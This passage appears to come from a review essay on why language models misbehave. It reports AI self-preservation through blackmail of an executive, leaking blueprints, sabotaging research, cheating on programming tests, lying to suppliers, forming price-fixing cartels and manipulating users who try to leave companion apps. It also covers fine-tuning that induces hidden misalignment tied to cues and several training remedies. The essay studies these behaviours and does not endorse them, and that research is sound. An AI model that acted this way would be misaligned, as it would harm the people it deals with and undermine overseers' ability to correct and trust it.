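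Fine-tuning on these pages did not cause emergent misalignment, which suggests that reading about villains is not enough to make the Assistant villainous. The researchers cleaned up the human-written text, paired each page with a suitable user prompt and trained three models on the pairs. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. Misalignment was more common when GPT-4o-mini used the same pages as inspiration for new questions and answers. Training on those examples made up to 10.4% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Under the same training settings, synthetic examples inspired by random pages led to only 4.0% misaligned answers, so the villainous content mattered as well as the form.

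Wang and colleagues found similar results with bad data written by people, including real code with security holes and wrong answers to mathematics problems. Models that stayed coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time, and the toxic persona feature was barely active. This is less surprising for honest mistakes, since a wrong answer in mathematics suggests that the author was confused rather than malicious.

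According to Vetter and colleagues, fine-tuning may attach a character the model already knows to the role of the Assistant. A harmful reply in an assistant's voice does this efficiently, while a bully's blog post leaves unclear how the bully relates to the Assistant. Sales chats fall in between, because people wrote them but they have the form of helpful replies. The chemistry answers from a public question-and-answer site also had that form, and training on them did cause broad misalignment in the earlier experiment. Researchers could separate the effects of authorship and format by having people write deceptive replies in an assistant's usual format and comparing them with a language model's version of the same replies.

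Removing villainous text from pretraining data could backfire. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models pretrained on more toxic text were easier to detoxify afterwards. These models may represent toxic text more distinctly, which would make it easier to suppress.

### Whether the characters stay intact

Most of these explanations assume that fine-tuning changes which character a model plays but leaves the characters intact. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* challenges that assumption. In its main experiment, models played 100 people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and rated 30 statements about morality ten times each.

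GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% of the time after training on insecure code. Training on secure code raised this to 48%. In four families of models, the consistency of repeated answers fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. Much of the damage therefore came from fine-tuning on code of any kind. But the models didn't become generally incompetent. GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple lookup task with the same answer format.

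A switch to a villain character doesn't explain these ratings well. The original models rated care and fairness low when they played toxic characters, but most of the insecure-code models still rated both highly when answering without a role.

The researchers also looked for a loss of variety inside Qwen3-235B. They recorded its activations as it prepared to play 1,000 characters, then calculated how many directions the differences between characters effectively used:

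PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If three directions have variations of 1, 1 and 1, PR is 3. If the variations are 4, 1 and 1, PR falls to 2, because most of the variation is then along one direction. Moving every character equally far towards evil would leave PR unchanged. In the model's last layer, PR fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra fall was only half a percentage point.

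"Collapse" may be too strong a word. The average ratings of the different characters moved further apart after training on insecure code, so the models exaggerated some differences between people even as their answers became less stable. The speed of realignment also suggests that the damage was not severe, because 120 examples of secure code could hardly rebuild a lost ability to portray people. But Wang and colleagues measured only harmful answers after realignment, not the consistency of characters, so a model could behave well again and still be worse at playing roles.

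### What the tools could miss

Researchers may find stored characters partly because their tools are best at finding them. Marks and colleagues call this a possible "streetlight effect", after the person who searches for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Concepts a model learned from human writing may be easier for people to recognise than anything it developed during later training.

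The methods also limit what these studies can detect. Wang and colleagues used features from a base model, so a strategy that first appeared in later training would have no feature of its own. Vetter and colleagues could only detect changes in the strength of existing features. The main directions that separate Lu and colleagues' roles account for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the reply, but some of it could also matter for behaviour.

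There is good evidence that models reuse much of what they learned in pretraining. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its chat version, which they wouldn't if later training had replaced most of the base model's concepts. Marks and colleagues also describe features for sycophancy and secrecy that activate when people in ordinary text show those traits, and that produce the same traits in the Assistant when researchers amplify them.

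Evidence is missing for models with much more reward training. Most of the experiments here used brief fine-tuning, which leaves a model's internal concepts largely unchanged. A sales model trained for months to earn commission might mislead customers through a router, with no deceitful character for these tools to find. Researchers could look for this with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features from two models at once. They could train one on the sales model and its base model, pick out the features that exist only in the sales model, and check whether turning them down makes the model more honest.

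## AI assistants placed in human roles

Companies often give a chat model a job without training it further. They write a prompt that describes its position and goals, and connect it to email or a payment system. If the model then misleads someone, the cause could be the *role*, because people in that position, or characters in stories about it, often behave that way. It could be the *instruction*, if the prompt demands a result that honest methods can't deliver. Or it could be a *commercial incentive*, if someone earns more when the system behaves badly. Any of the three could produce the same dishonest email, but only misbehaviour that comes with the role is clearly an inherited failure.

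### The office assistant and the executive

In 2025, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. Each model played Alex, an AI system that could read every message and send its own without approval. In the main version, the prompt told Alex that its primary goal was to serve American interests. Alex then learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that a new executive called Kyle would replace Alex that day with a system that shared this outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair.

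Nobody told the model to threaten Kyle, but the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change his mind and that the chief executive was out of reach. Blackmail therefore looked like the only method that would work. Anthropic uses the term *agentic misalignment* for cases where a model deliberately chooses a harmful action like this to reach a goal or protect itself.

In a second version, the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement would have the same priorities. In a third, the model was safe from replacement but could leak defence blueprints to a rival firm that claimed to share its goal.

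| Model | Blackmail: conflicting goal and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
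| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

*Selected models, with 100 runs for each rate.*

Anthropic also ran control versions with no threat and no conflict. No model blackmailed anyone in these, and only one leaked anything, in one of 100 runs. So the role of office assistant, even with an executive's secret in the inbox, wasn't enough to cause the behaviour.

When the models had no goal that conflicted with the company's, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero, but Claude Opus 4's only fell to 86%. Opus 4 leaked the blueprints in 84% of runs when its goal was individual autonomy and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. An explicit rule against using people's personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Commercial incentive played no direct part, since nobody stood to make money from the blackmail.

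The lack of an acceptable alternative also mattered. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) describes a follow-up in which Gomez gave ten models a channel for reporting their concerns to someone outside the dispute. Blackmail fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. But Gomez found that two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, sometimes used sensitive information as a threat even when they had no conflicting goal and faced no imminent threat, so Anthropic's clean control result doesn't hold in every set-up.

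Hryszko's experiment changed only how the prompt described the model's relationship with the people around it, keeping the goals, instructions and constraints the same. The share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers that were coercive fell from 41.5% to 19.0%. The other three models tested gave too few coercive answers for a fall to be measurable.

### Whether the models were playing a part

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Herb Terrace, one of the ape researchers, later studied the recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues think that elaborate fictional scenes can likewise prompt a language model to produce the behavior researchers are looking for. That behavior may reveal little about how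 the model acts outside the scene, just as an actor's convincing performance as a gangster reveals little about how the actor behaves off stage.

They also argue that the cover story can make ordinary behaviour sound sinister. Suppose a prompt tells a model to recommend one dessert and then mentions that another is better. If the model wavers between them, nobody would consider it a threat to humanity, but some experiments on AI "scheming" have much the same structure.

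Anthropic accepts part of this. Its researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and deliberately closed off the harmless options. They also mention a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the affair looks like a plot device that the story has to use.

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before it acted. In 500 runs, it concluded that it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time and blackmailed in 6.5% of those runs. It concluded that the situation was real 21.4% of the time and blackmailed in 55.1% of those runs. If the model were only role-playing, we might expect more blackmail when it recognised that the scenario was fictional. But a character in a thriller also believes the situation is real, so the model's statement that it was real could be part of the role.

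The objection is a good reason not to treat 96% as a forecast of how often office assistants will blackmail people. It is less reassuring about a real inbox that resembled the fictional one, because a model with an email account would actually send the message, even if it were playing a role. And if role-play is the right explanation, the blackmail may still be an inherited failure, since the model would have learned the role from text.

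### Why Claude blackmailed

Anthropic later investigated the cause. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three hypotheses about the Claude 4 models:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
2. Something Claude learned in another part of its training, such as the part that builds capabilities, had generalised badly.
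3. The safety training had a gap, and in situations it didn't cover, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. This training had been enough for a chatbot, but it included almost nothing about how to behave when given an email account and a deadline.

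In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had the opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scene had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The safety training seems to have attached partly to the character Claude, as the persona selection model would predict. But the rate of misbehavior was still high under the name Claude, so playing someone else can't be the whole explanation.

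Kutasov and colleagues also point out that better safety data reduced the behaviour, and that further reinforcement learning didn't bring it back. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a remedy can work without revealing the cause. The reinforcement learning also used only tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether training on coding or other skills contributed to the original problem, which was part of the second hypothesis.

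### Teaching the reasons

As an obvious first remedy, the researchers generated thousands of scenes similar to the tests, each with an unethical way for an AI to reach its goal, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that didn't take it. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and respect rules, and removed those instructions before training. The AI still refused the unethical option in every example, but it now discussed its values and explained its choice more fully.

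| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of data | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals of similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with better reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More refusals with better reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

*Average over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.*

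The advice data are the most surprising because they look unlike the tests. In them, a user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude helps them think it through. Claude itself faces no temptation and takes no action. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%.

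The better refusals were a deeper imitation target than the plain ones because they included reasons as well as actions, and the extra depth made the model behave better. But the reasons came from Claude, which had been instructed to be ethical, not from a sample of human employees. A furniture company that recorded its sales staff's private reasoning would get a mix of good reasons for honesty and good excuses for dishonesty.

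Narrower training can also make test results overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenes like the ones in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from those scenes, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on such scenes.

Before any chat training, Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change how the model predicted AIs would behave. They trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. That experiment started from a different model and measured only blackmail, so its results aren't comparable with those in the table.

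Many of the stories described an ordinary difficult conversation and how the AI handled criticism or set a boundary. The stories weren't about blackmail, but adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure whether the stories' emphasis on psychological health matters, or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have the same effect.

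Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, and Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since. The score is encouraging, but newer models may have encountered the blackmail scenario in training and learned which answer people want. The models in the experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published that scenario. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't guarantee good behaviour in other situations.

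### Fiction about AIs as the source

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude resorted to blackmail because it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in science fiction often do. If they are right, the model inherited this failure from fictional AIs rather than from office workers. Human employees rarely blackmail an executive when they hear that they are about to lose their jobs, so a model that did so in 96% of runs imitated them very poorly.

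The blackmail tests are therefore poor evidence that imitating a whole employee makes a model manipulative. They suggest a different risk, that a model given an employee's job will imitate a fictional AI instead. Narrowing the fine-tuning data to one office task wouldn't remove that risk if the model had already been trained on the fiction. Researchers could test the science-fiction explanation by keeping the emails the same but making Alex a human assistant who is about to be dismissed. If blackmail became rare, that would be strong evidence for it.

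*Alignment Pretraining*, by Tice and colleagues, tests the effect of changing the text about AI in a model's training data. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most text about AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of situations with two options, one aligned and one misaligned.

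| What the model read | Before post-training | Before post-training, situations without matching documents | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

*Share of misaligned choices. In the last column, the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.*

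The model trained on ordinary text scored close to the 50% expected from random choice, so it showed little preference for either option. Removing text about AI from the training data improved its choices, and adding examples of AIs behaving well improved them far more. Those examples also helped in situations that none of the added documents covered. These results are direct evidence that descriptions of AIs influence how a model acts when it is cast as one.

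In the third row, the model that had read extra text about badly behaved AIs chose better after post-training than the one that had read ordinary text, which complicates any plan to censor science fiction. The researchers suggest that the bad examples may have made the behaviour easier to train away, as with toxic text in pretraining. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the model stayed worse than the ordinary one, at about 42%.

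The changes were also fairly specific to AIs in high-stakes situations. Before post-training, the good examples lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly affected the Big Five traits. Post-training then removed most of the differences in the darker traits. So the models seem to have learned how an AI should act when it could deceive or seize power more than they learned a different personality.

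The two studies got different results with stories. Tice and colleagues tried adding well-behaved AIs to classic fiction, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and these stories worked much less well than the synthetic documents. They suggest this may be because most of a story is about plot and scenery, or because a small model can't apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision. Claude is much larger than their model, and the stories in Anthropic's experiments narrated the AI's reasons in detail. In Tice and colleagues' study, the synthetic documents also had the advantage of closely resembling the test questions.

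Both studies used documents written by language models, and the tests in *Alignment Pretraining* were simple choices between two options. Neither study shows how much of the original blackmail came from stories about AIs and how much from stories about desperate people.

### Desperation and calm

Research on emotion suggests that human characters contribute too. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for representations of 171 emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling each emotion, then fed the stories back in and found a direction for each emotion by comparing its activations with the average across all emotions. They also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text. The directions responded to meaning as well as emotional words. For example,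 the fear direction became more active when the dose of Tylenol a user reported taking rose towards a dangerous level and the rest of the message stayed the same. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" because they affect behaviour, and don't claim that the model feels anything.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes an early version of Sonnet 4.5 playing Alex. The "desperate" direction was active while the model read Kyle's pleas to a colleague to keep the affair quiet. It became active again when the model, writing as Alex, noted that seven minutes remained and decided to blackmail Kyle. The model was using the same representation for a frightened human and for the AI it was playing.

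Without steering, this unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction raised the rate, and the "calm" direction lowered it. Crypto India Magazine's *Anthropic Finds ‘Emotion Vectors’ Inside Claude, And They’re Driving Dangerous Behavior* gives the rates as 72% with desperation and zero with calm. The role, the instruction and the emails were the same throughout, so the change came entirely from altering the model's internal state. The released version rarely blackmails.

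Other emotions had effects that seem similar to their effects in people. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with no leverage. Reducing nervousness made blackmail more likely.

Desperation had a similar effect on cheating. Anthropic gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The "desperate" direction grew more active with each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the task. Steering towards desperation increased cheating, and steering towards calm reduced it. Sometimes a model steered towards desperation cheated while its written reasoning remained composed, so a manager reading that reasoning might see no sign of pressure.

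The model may have inherited a readiness to cut corners under pressure, but the score also gave it a reason to cheat, so this failure isn't purely inherited. According to Anthropic, the emotion directions come from pretraining, and later training changes when they become active.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that the method can't distinguish an emotion from the situations that usually go with it. Stories about desperate people probably contain deadlines and few good options, so the "desperate" direction might partly represent being trapped. The steering results would look the same either way. This matters for safety because a company that monitored only emotions, or trained only for calm, could miss other features of the situation that push a model towards blackmail. It matters less for the question of inheritance, since a model could learn either one from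 writing about people.

### Running a business

Vending-Bench, a test by the AI security company Andon Labs, is closer to ordinary office work than blackmail is. A model spends a simulated year running a vending machine business, buying stock, setting prices and answering complaints. It starts with $500 and is prompted to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. According to Inc., Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

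Opus 4.6 achieved this partly by lying. According to Claude World, the model told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it had also been buying from their competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40%. The model also invented competing quotes for crisps, and its review of the year listed "refund avoidance" among its successes. In a version where it competed with three other AI-run businesses at one location, it organised them all into a price-fixing cartel.

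Human buyers also invent competing quotes, and shops stall over refunds, so the model could easily have learned this misconduct from text about business, without any stories about rebellious AI. But the instruction to do whatever it takes gave the model a motive to use these tactics, and might have suggested that the usual limits didn't apply. The simulated suppliers lost no real money, so the model may also have treated its lies as fair play, like bluffing in a game.

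Comparing models helps separate the effect of the instruction from that of the model's own disposition. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview fixed prices and lied about refunds, while Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and did not lie about refunds. Opus 4.8 also performed worse. Its honesty could be the reason, but at its highest effort setting it also had to compress its memory more than twice as often, and may have forgotten useful details.

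The improvement didn't last. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. When it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

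All these models had much the same role and goal, so the reason Opus 4.8 behaved better than the models before and after it must lie in their training. The results don't show whether reward training made the others more ruthless or safety training made Opus 4.8 more scrupulous, but they do show that a model can do a manager's job without adopting every bad habit the job encourages.

The tests would be more informative if they included a second prompt asking the model to make as much profit as it could honestly. If the lying stopped, the furniture company could prevent much of it by writing better instructions. If the lying continued, as disinformation did when El and Zou told their models to stay truthful, the problem would be in the model itself.

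No company made money from these simulated lies. In real use, the operator would receive the extra profit and would have less reason to examine how the model had earned it.

### Companions that delay a goodbye

Companion apps give their operators a much more direct commercial incentive. These apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and most earn more when people keep chatting. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six of them did when a user tried to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and sorted the replies by hand.

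| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user, hinting at something interesting to come, and describing a physical attempt to hold the user back. Some replies of the most common kind resemble what a friendly host says when a guest leaves, so the 37.4% may include some ordinary politeness, but it is harder to excuse a chatbot for telling someone that it exists only for them.

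The researchers then tested whether such replies prolong conversations. In one experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, kind farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
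| The chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| The user owes an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| There is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

When the chatbot promised one more thing, curiosity explained much of why people stayed. After its other replies, anger led people to send extra messages. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed, although several of the replies appealed to guilt. In a sample of the conversations that continued, about three-quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite to the chatbot even as it pressed them to stay.

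Flourish helps separate the effects of the companion role from those of commercial incentives. It is also a companion app, but it focuses on well-being, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. It never produced a manipulative farewell. De Freitas and colleagues take this as support for the idea that an app's purpose influences its behavior. At the least, it shows that an AI can play a companion without manipulating users into staying.

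Still, one app is a small comparison group, and Flourish differs from the others in more than its business model. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may have been possessive by design. A chatbot that "grabs" a departing user by the arm sounds more like romantic fiction than a requested product feature. The incentive also doesn't explain the order of the other five apps. Replika, which had no advertising, manipulated users more than twice as often as Chai, which carries advertising and had the lowest rate of the five.

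The instructions behind these characters aren't public, and neither is most of the training. A company could have asked for clinging farewells, rewarded them indirectly by training on engagement, or left them in place after noticing that they kept people online. Warmth training might also contribute, if a model that learns to sound affectionate also learns to sound hurt. A researcher with access to one of the apps could test these explanations by keeping the character fixed and comparing the underlying model before and after engagement training, with and without an instruction to let users go. If the clinging appeared before that training and without that instruction, the model probably learned it from people, or from the characters people write.

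## Attempts to teach a behaviour without the character behind it

If developers can teach a model a skill without its usual failings, the link between them is a tendency that training can break. A furniture company could then train a model to read customers as a salesperson does, but not to invent deadlines. Most experiments instead teach a model something harmful and try to stop it from spreading to other behaviour, which is easier to measure than whether a model has become honest without losing its charm.

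### Bad advice on one subject only

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, tried to make models that behave badly in one domain and normally everywhere else. Mixing bad medical advice with good advice on many other subjects didn't work. What did work was a penalty on changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. In outline, training then minimises

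L = −E[log π(a|s)] + λ KL(π, π₀)

The first term is the ordinary imitation loss on the bad advice. In the second, π₀ is the model before fine-tuning, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the new model's predictions on other subjects differ from π₀'s. The divergence is zero if those predictions haven't changed, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes any difference.

A model can therefore learn to give bad advice on one subject without turning bad in general. Without the penalty, it learns the general solution, and Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions to find out why. The general solution was more efficient, meaning that it lowered the training loss more for a given size of change to the model's weights. It was also more stable, meaning that the training loss rose less when they disturbed the solution slightly. The general solution also had more effect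 on the model's predictions of pretraining text, which suggests that "bad in general" was already a more important distinction for the model than "bad at medicine".

These measurements describe why training tends to produce the general solution, but nobody has shown that they can be used to predict the effects of a new dataset. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that they ran no pretraining experiments and that the measures lack a strong theoretical basis. In a pre-registered survey (one with its design fixed in advance), human experts failed to predict that narrow harmful training would make models broadly misaligned.

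The penalty discourages welcome changes along with unwelcome ones. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* judges such methods partly by whether the model can still learn the narrow bad behaviour, because a method that stopped the model from learning anything would prevent misalignment perfectly. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, in which the training data teach a wanted and an unwanted trait and both tend to spread. Over nine such set-ups, the penalty did worst overall of the four existing methods they tried.

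### The trade-off between learning and spreading

Mukherjee and colleagues measured how closely the spread of a behaviour follows its strength in the subject where the model learned it. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports and counted unsafe answers on that subject and on others, such as cooking and home repairs. For each pair of subjects, the results fell near a line:

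Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

p_in is the share of unsafe answers in-domain, and p_out is the share out-of-domain. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The line has intercept α and slope β. For models trained on medical advice and tested on questions about home repairs, the line explained 97% of the variation, even though the models came from four different families.

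Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the strength of ordinary regularisation mostly moves a model along its line, so the model spreads the behaviour less only because it has learned it less. Training only some of the layers can change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

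For example, if α is −0.5 in both cases and 90% of the medical answers are unsafe, early-layer training gives 0.63 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) − 0.5 = 0.63 × 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.31, which converts back to 62% unsafe answers about home repairs. Late-layer training gives 0.37 × 1.28 − 0.5 = −0.03, or 49%.

| Unsafe answers in-domain | Out-of-domain, early layers | Out-of-domain, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 16% |
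| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 62% | 49% |
| 99% | 83% | 64% |

*An illustration with α = −0.5 in both columns.*

Real intercepts differ, so the lines don't have to cross at 50% as they do here. But the benefit depends on how well the model has learned the behaviour. Mukherjee and colleagues paired early-layer and late-layer runs that had almost the same rate of unsafe answers in-domain. Across all pairs, late-layer training lowered the out-of-domain rate by a median of 2 percentage points. Among pairs where both runs gave unsafe answers at least half the time in-domain, the median reduction was 28 points.

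Developers would not normally train only the first three layers, so it is more useful to them to compare training the late layers with training the whole model. In Qwen2.5-14B, the model studied most, training only the late layers gave a lower slope than training the whole model for all ten pairs of subjects, typically by 0.28. Changing the regularisation settings never moved the slope by more than 0.13.

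Late-layer training did not stop sycophancy from spreading to other subjects. Whichever layers the researchers trained, a model that learned to flatter users about legal questions flattered them about as often on finance, security and sport. The researchers suggest that sycophancy spreads so easily that the model treats every subject like the one in its training data. This is a problem for a sales model, because agreeing with customers is closer to the failure a company would worry about than reckless advice on skateboarding is.

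The method probably also limits the spread of useful skills. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, late-layer training again gave flatter slopes on other kinds of text. A sales model trained this way on chats about chairs might be less likely to mislead people about desks, but also worse at explaining desks.

The line is less reliable for a model that wasn't used to fit it. For unsafe advice, its predictions for such a model were typically off by about 10 percentage points. The researchers also defined "unsafe" broadly. Their definition covered 25% of a large set of answers, while Betley and colleagues' criteria for misalignment covered 4% of the same answers. Much of what spread was therefore careless advice rather than the openly malicious answers the insecure-code models gave.

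### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting, which earlier experiments used to stop cheating from spreading to other behaviour, leaves the bad answers in the training data and adds an instruction to produce them. The developer removes the instruction before anyone uses the model. On the Bayesian account of fine-tuning, a bad answer given on request is weak evidence about the Assistant's character.

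Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, use the training loss to explain why a model learns less of a behaviour when the training prompt already asks for it. Suppose a model would answer a maths question in Spanish with a probability of 0.001. Training on a Spanish answer then starts from a loss of 6.9, which pushes the model hard towards Spanish. If adding "You always speak in Spanish" to the prompt raises that probability to 0.9, the loss starts at only 0.1 and the model has little left to learn.

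In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included an instruction about Spanish, a technique called inoculation, the model later answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation. The model learned one trait without the other even though the two had appeared together in every example. The separation was incomplete, since inoculating against Spanish also weakened the model's tendency to use capitals.

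The same group then used a single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another contained cheating, and the third contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment in all three, and the models kept the narrow behaviour. A placebo instruction with similar wording but no mention of bad code had no such effect on the insecure-code model, so the instruction's meaning matters.

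Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model can learn a useful skill from flawed examples. In one experiment, every training solution to a programming problem cheated by working only for the visible test. When the training prompts asked for this, the model cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained without the request. With two of the four instructions tested, it also did better than before training, probably because the cheating solutions still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code.

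In another experiment, a small model learned maths from conversations in which the user was always right and the model always praised them. Telling the model during training that the user's answer was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later, but usually also slightly reduced its accuracy on the maths it had practised. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

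Instructions that draw out more of the bad behaviour before training generally work better, so a developer can compare several before choosing one. But the developer has to know what the bad behaviour is, and the model has to be able and willing to produce it on request. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training, and two of their six models became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

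A sales company might also keep its model from learning to persuade if it used an instruction such as "You are a manipulative salesperson", which covers persuasion as well as deceit. A more specific instruction, such as "You invent deadlines to close sales", should let the model learn more from the rest of the chat, but it wouldn't keep the model from learning tricks the company hadn't noticed.

### Bad behaviour that stays hidden

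A model treated for misalignment can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when something in a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Conditional misalignment* for three common remedies: diluting the bad data, training on good data afterwards, and giving the bad behaviour an acceptable reason.

| Training | Cue added to the test | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
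|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% good chats | Answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | Answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | "Fishing trip" instead of "road trip" | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | The question is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

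*The fish-recipe rates are for one question, about being bored on a trip. The others are averages over the standard questions.*

The last row suggests that, in GPT-4.1, the innocent reason in the security-class control tied some of the broad change to classroom requests instead of preventing it. GPT-4o, which the original experiment used, hardly showed the effect, with a rate of 0.3% under the same cue.

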